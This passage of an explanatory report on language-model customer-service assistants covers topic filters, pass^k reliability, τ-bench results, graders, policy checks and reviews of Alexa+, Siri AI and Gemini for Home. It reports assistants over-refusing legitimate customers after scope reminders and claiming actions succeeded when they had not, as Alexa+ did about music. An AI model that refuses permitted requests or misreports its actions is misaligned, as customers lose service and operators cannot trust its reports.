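| Qwen-3 (30 billion) | 24% → 97% | 85% → 86% |
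| GPT-5 | 63% → 73% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% → 94% | 97% → 57% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 18% → 69% | 74% → 37% |

A one-sentence reminder fixed most of the problem for Llama 3.3 with almost no downside, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse four in ten of the customers it was meant to serve. The effect also depended on the language of the conversation. With the reminder, Mistral accepted slightly more in-domain questions in English, but its acceptance rate in Hindi fell from 67% to 19%. A company that counts only refused off-topic questions would mistake both the Gemini and Mistral results for successes.

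Telling Flash-Lite instead to restate the question in its simplest form before answering had a milder effect. The model still accepted 82% of in-domain questions and refused 71% of the disguised ones.

### Guardrails for topic

A topic guardrail is a separate program that checks whether a message belongs to the assistant's role before the model answers. Unlike the detectors that route messages, it compares the message with a description of the whole role instead of a list of intents. So it can accept the question about the cello, which matches no intent, and reject the one about the pizza.

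Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency built small classifiers that read a system prompt and a user message and give the probability that the message is off-topic. Real customers' messages don't exist before launch, so they had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of prompt and message, half of them off-topic, and trained the classifiers on some of these. On 17,201 pairs that they had kept out of training, the best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off-topic. It took 0.03 seconds per message.

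GPT-4o nearly matched this with only an instruction to refuse off-topic questions. It caught 97% of them, and 94% of its refusals were justified. Instructions work much less well in some other models. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text, and found that limits set only through prompts produced almost no refusals in some settings.

In Chua and colleagues' test, half of the messages were off-topic. Few companies receive anything like that many, and the difference changes what a good score means. Suppose the airline gets 10,000 messages, 5% of them off-topic, and buys a filter that catches 95% of the off-topic ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest:

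- off-topic messages blocked: 500 × 0.95 = 475
- legitimate messages blocked: 9,500 × 0.02 = 190
- share of blocked messages that were legitimate: 190 ÷ (475 + 190) = 29%

Nearly three in ten of the people the filter turns away are customers with an on-topic question. That share rises as off-topic messages become rarer, even though the filter stays the same.

| Share of messages that are off-topic | Off-topic messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked |
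|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 5% | 475 | 190 | 29% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |

The airline should also subtract the off-topic questions that the model would refuse without the filter. A model that refuses 98% of them, as GPT-5 did with the exam questions, would answer only about 10 of the 500. The filter would then inconvenience 190 customers to prevent about 10 off-topic answers, which is justified only if those answers could do serious harm. The filter would help a weak model more. The smallest Llama in Lei and colleagues' tests refused 25% of direct questions, so it would answer about 375 of the 500, and the filter would cut that to about 20.

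A customer whose message is blocked can continue more easily if the reply offers a way to do so, such as "I can help with your trip. Is this about a booking or a bag?" The system in *Don't Shoot The Breeze* checks each new sentence against the conversation so far, which helps with messages like "the Friday one" that make no sense on their own. It also checks the assistant's own sentences, so it can catch a reply that goes off topic after an innocent question.

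Topic filters do little against the other two kinds of scope drift. A question about insulin doses shares most of its words with one about insulin in baggage, and a demand for a refund is clearly on topic. The airline should enforce its refund rule in code, so that no refund is issued unless the fare allows it, whatever the model writes. The model could still promise a refund, so the airline should also check outgoing replies for promises of money.

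### Which questions should the airline want answered?

All these tests count any answer outside the role as a failure, but the language model was added to answer questions that nobody had programmed. Foosherian and colleagues counted GPT-4's answer about Germany as a benefit, while Dhavalikar and Vijayan counted similar answers as errors. A company therefore has to decide which of these answers it wants before it can measure drift.

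In deciding whether an assistant should answer a question, it is more useful to consider what happens to a customer who acts on a wrong answer than how close the question is to the company's business. Tessa's harmful replies were about eating, the subject it was there to discuss, whereas telling a bank's customer where Germany is harms nobody. It is also useful to consider whether customers will take the answer as the company's own word, as they would with a baggage rule but not with a restaurant tip.

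By that measure, the airline should let the model say how long the train to the airport takes, with a link to the timetable. The model should answer questions about insulin in the hold with the approved paragraph and refer questions about doses to a doctor or pharmacist. It can decline a request for a cover letter in one friendly sentence, since writing one would cost the airline money and bring it nothing. An eating disorders charity, by contrast, would have its assistant decline even ordinary questions about calories.

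The system prompt should give these decisions as examples, because "discuss only air travel" leaves it unclear whether the model should answer a question about the train. In Lei and colleagues' tests, fuller prompts raised Qwen-3's refusals of direct off-topic questions from 30% to 82%, while its acceptance of proper questions fell from 77% to 71%. The airline will still get some of its choices wrong at first. It can find these mistakes by keeping the declined messages and having someone read a sample every week. If thirty passengers have asked about the same train, that will show that the assistant should answer questions about it.

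## Why does the same request get different results?

Two passengers hold the same non-refundable fare and ask the airline's assistant for a refund in the same words. It tells one "I'm afraid this fare isn't refundable" and the other "Sorry, we can't refund this ticket." The difference is harmless, and the airline may even want it. But if a third passenger gets a refund, the airline has treated equal customers unequally and can't explain why. Its old assistant could not be inconsistent in this way, because a scripted flow either refunds a given fare or doesn't. A language model that writes its own replies and calls its own tools can vary in both wording and outcome, for the same reasons.

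### Where the variation comes from

The obvious cause is sampling. When the model starts its reply to the refund request, it might give "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.95 and "Certainly" 0.03. About 3 replies in 100 will then begin with "Certainly", and the most likely continuation is a promise of a refund. An agent makes hundreds of such choices in a conversation, and some determine which tool it calls.

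Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, at a temperature of zero wherever the supplier allowed it, and the same model still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. With sampling off, the remaining variation comes from arithmetic, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. A machine that kept only three digits would get 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it added from left to right, and 101 if it added the two small numbers first. Real machines keep more digits, but a supplier's server handles many customers' requests together, and the order of its additions can depend on how busy it is. The tiny difference changes the output only when two possible next words are almost tied,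 but every later word then depends on which one the program picked.

Customers also word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways. Most models handled tool failures and renamed data fields well, but some did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, and the newest models were only modestly better.

The same message can also get a different reply later in a conversation, because the model reads the whole transcript each time. A date the customer has since corrected, or an earlier off-topic answer, can influence the next reply.

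Finally, the supplier may change the model. Most companies rent a language model over the internet, and a supplier can put a newer version behind the same name, so the assistant behaves differently even though the airline's instructions haven't changed. Suppliers also offer dated versions, such as gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14, which Im (2026) used in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. A dated version should stay the same until the supplier withdraws it, which gives the airline time to test the next one.

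### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure variation in outcome with pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. If it succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, then:

pass^k = p × p × … × p (k times)

| Success on one attempt | All 4 attempts | All 8 attempts | At least 1 of 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
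| 90% | 66% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | Almost 100% |

If eight passengers have the same problem, an assistant that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of serving all eight properly.

The last column shows a different measure, pass@k, which is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It suits a programmer who can run a tool eight times and keep the best result, but a passenger gets only one booking. The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse, and *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes pass^k as success at least once, which is pass@k.

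Counting a task as solved after one success can make an erratic model look excellent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks that change records. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20, an estimate of how often a model succeeds in all 20 runs, was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, and second on pass^20, with 46.9%. Pass^20 slightly overstates the share of tasks a model completed every time, because it raises each task's success rate to the twentieth power, and a task with 19 successes still counts for 0.36. GPT-5.2's pass^20 was 11.8%, although it completed only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) every time.

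An average over many tasks also hides which tasks fail. Suppose an assistant succeeds on 80% of its attempts at ten tasks. If it always completes eight and always fails the other two, its average pass^8 is 80%, and the airline can send those two tasks to its staff. If it instead completes each task 80% of the time, its average pass^8 is 17%, and the airline can't rely on it for any of them.

### The τ-bench tests

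Many pass^k figures come from τ-bench, which the customer-service company Sierra launched in June 2024. One language model plays a customer with a problem, and the model under test acts as the assistant. The assistant gets a written company policy and a set of tools. According to *CAST* (2026), the airline part has 50 tasks, 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, six of which change data. In some tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the assistant has to refuse.

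At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in, so fluent writing doesn't improve the result. An assistant that writes "Done, you're on the Friday flight" without changing the booking fails. The test also checks that the assistant gave the customer any information the task requires.

τ²-bench (2025) added telecoms support, where the customer has to operate their own phone and the assistant has to guide them. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* describes the 2026 version, which adds live voice calls and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. It also corrects tasks from the older versions.

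When the tests were first run in 2024, the best models, such as GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Their pass^8, the chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25% on the retail tasks. By early 2026 the best text models succeeded on about 85% of single attempts at the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*. Voice agents on simulated calls reached 67% in April 2026, up from 30% eight months earlier.

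The table gives some 2026 results for both measures. The first three rows come from *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), and the banking rows from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*.

| Tasks | Model | One attempt | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 46.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| Telecoms | GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 19.3% |
| Banking, at launch in March | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
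| Banking, some months later | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more reliable than GPT-5.4 on the airline tasks, completing 72% of them in all four attempts. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, slightly ahead of Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

GPT-5.4's failures on the airline tasks were partly predictable. It succeeded 64% of the time on average, and its pass^4, the chance of succeeding at a task in all four attempts, was 46%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^4 would have been only 17%, so much of its failure rate came from tasks it failed nearly every time.

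An audit that Rabanser and colleagues cite found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, so some early failures came from the tests rather than the models. The corrected version still covers less than half of the policy's rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) counts a rule as covered if at least three tasks involve breaking it. By that measure, the airline tasks cover 31% or 46% of the rules, depending on which language model does the counting. A model could do well on all 50 tasks and still break a rule that none of them tests.

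An assistant can also reach the correct final state without following the procedure. Kang and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's successful telecoms conversations for steps such as identifying the customer, diagnosing before repairing, and getting consent. Only 35% included every required step in the right order.

### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of general research tasks. They borrowed their approach from aviation and nuclear engineering, and divided reliability into four parts with twelve measures:

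- Consistency is whether repeated attempts end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness is whether the model copes with rewordings, failing tools and changes in data format.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The overall score averages the first three. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

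They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency had improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of steps on each attempt but in a different order, which matters if one step makes another impossible. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

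This result depends partly on how the researchers define consistency. Their outcome score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. A model that used to fail a task every time and now completes it three times in five has become more useful, but its consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.04. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with an accuracy of 32.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.69, and another with 78.5% and 0.50. The first is more consistent largely because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. The airline would learn more from pass^k, which gives no credit for repeated failure.

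Some newer models have improved quickly on pass^k. On Sierra's banking tasks, pass^4 was 36% of the single-attempt score for GPT-5.2 and 55% for GPT-5.5. On the business tasks with 20 attempts, the corresponding share rose from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra. The two tests are very different and both comparisons cover only OpenAI's models, but they suggest that these models have become more consistent since GPT-5.2. Kimi-K3, however, shows that a capable 2026 model can still be erratic.

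### Grading the assistant's own conversations

Unlike a benchmark, a company's real conversations have no answer key, so companies often use a second language model to grade from each transcript whether the assistant did well. Im tested how far such a grader can replace the answer key.

The study ran 2,160 conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and its smaller version as the assistants. Two people labelled 120 of them for whether the assistant had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and changed data only when it should. Im then compared their labels with four automatic evaluators: the benchmark's answer key, a language model reading the transcript, the same model given the policy document as well, and a simple program that checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened.

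The four evaluators agreed with the people about whether the policy was followed in 60 to 67% of conversations. Always answering "compliant" would have matched the people in 69%. With 120 conversations, the gap could be chance, but none of the evaluators did better than that fixed answer. The people also found the question hard. They agreed with each other on 65% of the conversations at first, and on 74% after meeting to settle their criteria.

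The graders were also lenient about the most serious errors. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the assistant had changed data when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation that the airline doesn't let passengers cancel. The model reading the transcript passed all 11, with or without the policy. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger grader, passed six. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered entirely correct. The simple program caught all 11 and rejected two of the 55.

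The program's success depends on the benchmark's list of tasks that should end in a change, and the airline would have to write that list itself. The program also can't distinguish a correct change from an incorrect one, and it missed 25 conversations in which the assistant made an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time. Im and a colleague did the labelling, though neither could see the evaluators' verdicts.

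The transcript grader gave the same verdict twice in 98% of conversations but agreed with the answer key in only 56%, so repeating the grading would not have revealed the problem. A steady 95% compliance rate on a dashboard may therefore reflect little more than a grader's tendency to pass polite conversations.

Before the airline relies on a grader, its staff should label a few hundred conversations, including some known violations, and check how many violations the grader catches. The airline can also replace the broad question about compliance with narrow ones that a program can answer from the log, such as whether the assistant refunded a non-refundable fare or whether the customer confirmed before the booking changed.

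### Leaving the procedure to code

The surest way to reduce variation in results is to give the model fewer decisions. Suppose an agent must make six correct decisions to move a flight, and gets each one right 98% of the time. It then succeeds 0.98^6 = 89% of the time, and serves eight customers in a row correctly 38% of the time. If a programmed flow runs the procedure and the model only picks the flow and the date, the model makes just two decisions. It then succeeds 96% of the time, and serves eight customers in a row correctly 72% of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent and the flow has no faults.

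Describing the procedure to the model is a poor substitute. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a complete diagram of the steps for each kind of request and let it follow the diagram by itself. Its pass^4 fell from 57.5% to 35.0% on 40 retail tasks and rose only from 25.0% to 32.5% on 40 telecoms tasks. FlowAgent, which puts the procedure in the model's instructions and uses code to reject some wrong steps, reached 35.0% on the same telecoms tasks.

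As in the old design, somebody has to write and maintain each programmed flow. The airline has reason to do that work for refunds, cancellations and booking changes, as it does for fixed replies about medicines, but answers to a question about the cello can vary without much harm.

### Checking an action before it happens

An airline that wants an agent's flexibility can check each change before it takes effect. The simplest check is ordinary code that inspects the details of the tool call. Kang and colleagues found that this kind of code could enforce 14 of the 43 rules in the τ-bench airline policy, such as limits on the number of passengers. The other rules depend on the conversation or on records the agent must look up first.

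In tests, coded checks made GPT-5.4 more consistent but less helpful. Its chance of completing an airline task on all four of four attempts (pass^4) rose from 46% to 52%, while its single-attempt score fell from 64% to 57.5%. It refused forbidden requests more often, but its success with permitted ones fell from 43% to 21%.

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide uses a second copy of the model. Before launch, GPT-5.4 turns the written policy into a diagram of steps, which people check. During a conversation, the second copy compares the transcript with the diagram before each reply, finds the first unfinished step, and adds a reminder to the agent's input. Ordinary code tracks each request's progress. If the agent tries to change data too early, the program removes the call and sends another reminder. PolicyGuard, an earlier system by the same group, uses a model to check only data changes.

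| Tasks | No checks | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The table gives GPT-5.4's pass^4. The big gain is in telecoms, where more than half of the rules set an order of steps, compared with about one in 20 in the airline and retail policies. An assistant that skips a diagnosis has gone wrong long before it tries to change anything, so PolicyGuard checks too late to help. PolicyGuide's four-point lead over PolicyGuard on the airline tasks could be due to chance, and so could all the differences in retail.

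Two other models also had higher pass^4 scores on the airline tasks with PolicyGuide, rising from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers who invented reasons why they qualified for a forbidden change succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, down from 20.0%.

PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents per conversation and makes conversations five to six times as long. The average retail conversation took 194 seconds, up from 35. For most airlines, checking only the changes is probably the better choice. The block works only once per customer message, so if an agent immediately repeats a forbidden call, the second call is allowed. For refunds, the airline should keep the block in place until the conditions are met.

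A badly built check can do harm. Im also tested checks done by a language model and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes, which occurred in 11.1% of conversations without the checks. In one retail conversation, the checker rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it had received no confirmation that the order was still pending. The database had returned that status, but the program passed on only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at about character 950. After the five rejections, the program blocked the change and ended the conversation.

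PolicyGuide's checker may have done better because it read the whole conversation and used a newer model. An airline can avoid this kind of failure by having the check read the booking's status directly from the database.

### More thought for hard requests

Chen and colleagues add checks only where a request seems likely to go wrong. They use a short prompt to have the model label the conversation so far as simple or complex. "Exchange it if you have the blue one, otherwise refund me" counts as complex, because the assistant has to remember the second choice until it knows whether the first is possible. Once a conversation is labeled complex, the assistant may ask the customer to settle contradictions. Before making any change, it also checks that it has the right order and details, and that the change won't block something else the customer wants.

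In one study, researchers ran 114 retail tasks four times each and counted a task as passed if at least three attempts succeeded. They had already used transcripts of the ordinary assistant to identify 61 tasks with conflicting demands. The other 53 were routine.

| Assistant and simulated customer | Conflicting tasks passed, before → after | Routine tasks passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, with Gemini 2.5 as the customer | 37 → 45 | 30 → 29 |
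| GPT-5.5, with Gemini 2.5 as the customer | 48 → 53 | 48 → 36 |
| Gemini 3.5, with Gemini 3.5 as the customer | 41 → 45 | 48 → 48 |

The method helped with conflicting tasks in all three setups, but GPT-5.5 lost 12 routine tasks and did worse overall. Chen and colleagues write that routine requests can dilute the benefit, but dilution would only shrink the overall gain, not cause a loss. If, as they report, only conflicting tasks received the extra thought, something else caused the drop, perhaps partly ordinary variation between runs.

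Some of the method's eight additional passes may also be due to chance, since only 29 of the 456 conversations in the first setup received the extra thought. Because it adds little computation, the airline could still try it on bookings with several passengers or fallback plans, as long as it also measures the effect on simple ones.

### Testing before every model change

A few successful trials are weak evidence that the assistant does a task reliably. If it fails one time in ten, five test runs will all succeed 59% of the time. The airline needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 if the assistant fails one time in a hundred.

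Testing on that scale is affordable. Im's 2,160 simulated conversations cost about $88, including grading. At that rate, 30 runs for each of the airline's 40 intents would cost about $50, though the strongest models cost more. The airline can reserve tests with hundreds of runs for refunds and cancellations.

The runs should include requests made late in a conversation, as well as the rewordings, changed data formats and failing tools that Rabanser and colleagues recommend. They also suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real customers. Im proposes keeping the log of every test, rerunning the tests for each new version, and having a person check only the conversations whose results changed.

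The airline can then stay on a dated version of its model while it tests the next one, and compare the two task by task, since an average score can hide a decline in one task. If moving a flight used to work every time and now works nine times in ten, better answers to baggage questions could easily keep the average from falling.

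## What happened when the big voice assistants were rebuilt?

The airline can test each new version of its model and keep the old one if the new one does worse on a task. Amazon, Apple and Google have had a harder job, because they were replacing assistants that people already used every day. Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant began as intent-based assistants, and people used them mostly for tasks such as setting timers, playing songs and switching on lights. Since 2025, all three companies have rebuilt their assistants around a language model. There seem to be no public error rates that compare the old and new versions, so the evidence comes from reviewers, users and the companies.

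### Alexa+

Amazon announced a new Alexa in September 2023 but did not start rolling it out, as Alexa+, until March 2025. Del Rey (2025), in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback*, attributes the delay to organisational dysfunction, technical problems and, later, slow responses. According to Tangermann, in *Amazon's New AI-Powered Alexa Is a Half-Working Mess*, Rohit Prasad, who led Amazon's AI team, told the Financial Times two months before the rollout that "hallucinations have to be close to zero". That aim makes sense for a product this widely used, because at a hypothetical 100 million requests a day, one false answer in a thousand would mean 100,000 false answers a day.

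9to5Mac's *Amazon's rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple's slow pace with next-gen Siri* describes Alexa+ as a blend of a language model's conversation and the old Alexa's programmed skills, such as timers, music and control of household devices. The old commands should therefore still work, and customers should also be able to combine them. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, gave Del Rey the example of telling Alexa to start dimming the lights every night at 8:30 and then lock the doors. He said that setting this up in the old Alexa app took at least a dozen and a half steps.

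Early reviewers found that Alexa+ was much better at conversation but handled some of the old commands less well. Kevin Roose of the New York Times told it to cancel an alarm, a command he had given "probably 1,000 times", and nothing happened. He judged it "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge waited up to 15 seconds for some replies, and more than ten seconds for the weather. Amazon's executives conceded that there were still "edges to sand".

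The most favourable detailed comparison with the old Alexa is Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed*. Its reviewer, Daniel Wroclawski, got access in October 2025 and used Alexa+ at home with his family. The old Alexa needed exact phrases such as "turn on the kitchen sink light". Alexa+ also understood "the light over the sink", and when he remarked that the bathroom was damp, it switched on the extractor fan. (Pattison Tuohy could not get it to control her bathroom fan properly.) It accepted several commands in one sentence, and it understood his five-year-old, whose pauses and repeated words had regularly caused the old version to fail.

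Wroclawski called Alexa+ a much better assistant but also found faults that are hard to predict. For weeks it did not recognise a motorised curtain in his kitchen, and then one day it did. It got both addresses wrong when he ordered an Uber, although it gave his home address correctly when asked. It recalled his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly, but two weeks later it needed several prompts to find it.

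### Half of 135 tasks

In August 2026, more than a year into the rollout, the technology reviewer David Pogue, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, gave Alexa+ 135 tasks and found that it got about half of them right. It did well on general questions, such as which train would get him to New York by 11:30. He called the calendar commands "rock-solid", and he could order an Uber just by asking for one. Most of the failures he describes came when Alexa+ had to operate another service or device:

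- **Music.** He asked for "Take Five" by Dave Brubeck and got two other pieces, then 23 seconds of silence.
- **Shopping.** It quoted $639 for a laptop while its own screen showed $696.
- **Devices.** It could read the temperature from his thermostat but not change it, and the Alexa app listed his Sonos speaker as a light.
- **Food delivery.** He chose Grubhub over Uber Eats several times in a row, and it kept asking him which he preferred.

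It also invented facts about itself. When he asked how to see his past commands, it directed him through three menu options in the Alexa app, none of which existed. Like the login policy that Cursor's support bot made up, these were probably details that are true of other products, since many apps do have a "More" button and an "Activity" page.

Alexa+ asked a user when he needed a plumber and displayed four possible answers, the first of them "ASAP". He said "ASAP", and it replied, "I'm Alexa, not Shaq." It had presumably misheard him. A programmed flow would have prevented this error, because an assistant that expects one of four answers can match the sound to the closest of the four.

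Pogue's test was limited to one reviewer and one device, an Echo Show on loan from Amazon. He took many of his requests from Amazon's list of "50+ things to try", so the test leans towards newly advertised features rather than the timers and lights that people use most. He also did not try the same tasks on the old Alexa. The music failures occurred because Alexa+ had listed his Spotify account as free, and free accounts do not allow requests for particular songs. Removing the account and adding it again fixed the problem.

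The account setting explains why he got the wrong songs, but Alexa+ should still have reported correctly what it was playing. It told him that "Take Five" was playing when it wasn't. Later it announced a new playlist of Broadway opening numbers, a feature that works only with Amazon's own music service, and played the finale of *Company*. Del Rey had met the same fault in July 2025, when Alexa+ told him that Spotify was playing and the room was silent. This is the same kind of error as the airline's false "Done, you're on the Friday flight," and a year of updates had not fixed it.

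Amazon replied that customers were using Alexa+ more and giving increasingly positive feedback, and that Pogue's account "does not reflect the experience most customers are having". It also said it had begun fixing several of the bugs. It did not give a success rate, which would have shown whether Pogue's experience was typical.

Pogue and Wroclawski disagree less than their headlines suggest. Wroclawski compared Alexa+ with an assistant he had found increasingly unreliable, while Pogue mostly checked whether Alexa+ did what Amazon advertised. An assistant can be far better than its predecessor and still fail half the tasks on a list like Pogue's.

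### Apple drops its hybrid

In June 2024, Apple showed a version of Siri that could find a podcast a friend had recommended in a message or an email and act on it inside an app. Apple expected to release it that December or, failing that, the following spring. In March 2025, Apple postponed the features to 2026.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in an interview for *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025). Apple had planned two versions of the underlying design. The first worked well enough to demonstrate, but after engineers spent months improving its searches and the range of actions it could take in apps, it was still not reliable enough to release. Apple then moved to the second version, which it had always meant to build. Federighi denied that Apple had started over. He said the first design was "sort of half" of the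 second, which extended the new approach to everything Siri does.

He was more specific at a staff meeting that August, according to MacRumors' *LLM Siri*, telling employees that Apple had tried to merge a system that handled existing commands with one based on language models, and that the merger had not worked. iClarified (2026) reports him saying that Apple "initially wanted to do a hybrid architecture", but that this would not reach "Apple quality".

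Neither account includes an example of a failed request, so outsiders can only guess at the reason. A likely one is that a single personal request can need both the old system and the new one. "Text Eric that I'll be late for the dinner he emailed me about" combines an old command, sending a message, with a search that only the new system could do. If each system keeps its own record of the conversation, one of them will be missing something. An airline assistant gets such requests less often, because a customer who asks about insulin and then moves a flight has made two separate requests. Apple also moved Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had run the Vision Pro headset, so both the design and the leadership changed between the version that failed and the one that shipped.

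Apple (2026) announced the result in June as Siri AI, "rebuilt from the ground up". The system Apple describes still has programmed parts. Its system orchestrator connects the models to an index of the user's data and to a "toolbox" of app actions, both on the device, so ordinary software still sends the message or opens the garage door. Apple seems to have dropped a second, older system that interpreted some of the requests.

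### Siri since September 2026

The new Siri reached the public in mid-September 2026, and reviewers who had long mocked Siri liked it. David Pogue ran 125 tests and called it "a life changer". Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) agrees that it works well, but notes that the failures were concentrated where Siri has to connect to other apps, including Apple's own Health app.

Pogue's tests of Siri and Alexa+, about a month apart, are the closest to a direct comparison of the two assistants. He was enthusiastic about Siri, so it is unlikely that he was simply hard on AI assistants. But he had used the test version of Siri all summer and knew what it could do, whereas his Alexa+ session began with setting up unfamiliar equipment. He also asked the two assistants different questions, and an assistant on a phone has far fewer outside devices to control.

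*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), a 24-hour log, gives a better picture of daily use. Siri found Pogue's flight time, his hotel membership number and, from his photographs, the name of a barbecue restaurant he had once visited. When he asked for the nearest food, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked government building. It also answered general questions, such as which three women in Greek mythology shared one eye. But many of the successes drew on personal data, which fits the view in *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026) that Apple's models are weaker than its rivals' but Siri is useful because it is built into the phone and can use the data on it.

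The complaints are mostly about things Siri could already do. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls the new version "really capable" but reports that it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. *Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) is a podcaster's notes on using Siri through October. Siri told her when her new devices would be ready to collect, and it brought up a hotel confirmation number while her call to the hotel was still ringing. But the command that opens her garage now takes five to ten seconds, and Siri sometimes won't send a message through the Telegram app, though it usually does.

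Testers of the summer's unfinished versions had also reported gains on some routine tasks. In Techlicious's side-by-side comparison with the old Siri, the new one could switch on a 7:30 alarm, list the other alarms set for about that time, and then switch those on too, because it kept track of what "those" meant. MacStories set several timers with one command. But when Gizmodo asked Siri to rotate a photograph, which is one of the actions Apple lists, it opened the cropping tool and left the user to do the rotation.

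### Gemini for Home

Google began moving its speakers and displays from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home in the autumn of 2025, and the first year went badly. In August 2026, Forkast reported that The Verge's reviewers found Gemini slower than the old assistant. The same month, TechRadar's *'I just hope this all gets fixed soon'* reported users' complaints that Google was adding voice features while others were still missing or broken.

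Google's own lists of repairs are the best record of what was going wrong, because a company doesn't announce a fix for a fault it never had:

| 2026 | What Google repaired or improved |
|---|---|
| Early September | Setting alarms; adding items to lists; commands that combine media with household devices |
| Late October | Confused voice commands; silent alarms; speaker groups that disappeared |
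| Early November | Slow timers; sleep timers that were sometimes not set; needless refusals; guessing which device the user meant |
| Late November | Slow responses to common household commands; follow-up commands; stopping music |

*Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the September round of repairs. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) covers the next two rounds and calls lights and timers "recurring headaches". *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) covers the last. One of the November repairs lets Gemini ask which device the user means when several match a request, as intent-based assistants did when a confidence score was doubtful.

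The repairs seem to have worked. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, reports that people who had put off the change were surprised at how quickly the lights responded. One user who had switched a year earlier wrote that the devices had gone "from unusable to usable". These are forum comments, but a colleague of Steele's who reviews such devices noticed the same improvement in lights and timers.

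Google Assistant was also getting worse while Gemini got better, which complicates any comparison. Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, and some users suspect this was meant to make Gemini look good. Google presented the first round as a way to concentrate on quality, while Steele describes the second as aimed at moving people to Gemini. The old Alexa may have declined in a similar way, since both Del Rey and Wroclawski had found it deteriorating for years. Whether people call a new assistant better or worse may therefore depend on whether they compare it with the old one at its best or after it was neglected.

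In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (December 2026), Grush found that Gemini worked fairly well on Google's own speakers, even very old ones, but less well with other companies' equipment. One cheap smart plug stopped working. His JBL display did not get the upgrade and still runs a reduced version of Google Assistant, which now answers "I'm sorry, I didn't understand" more often. Special commands for Sonos speakers can break completely once a household switches to Gemini.

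### Why did familiar commands get worse?

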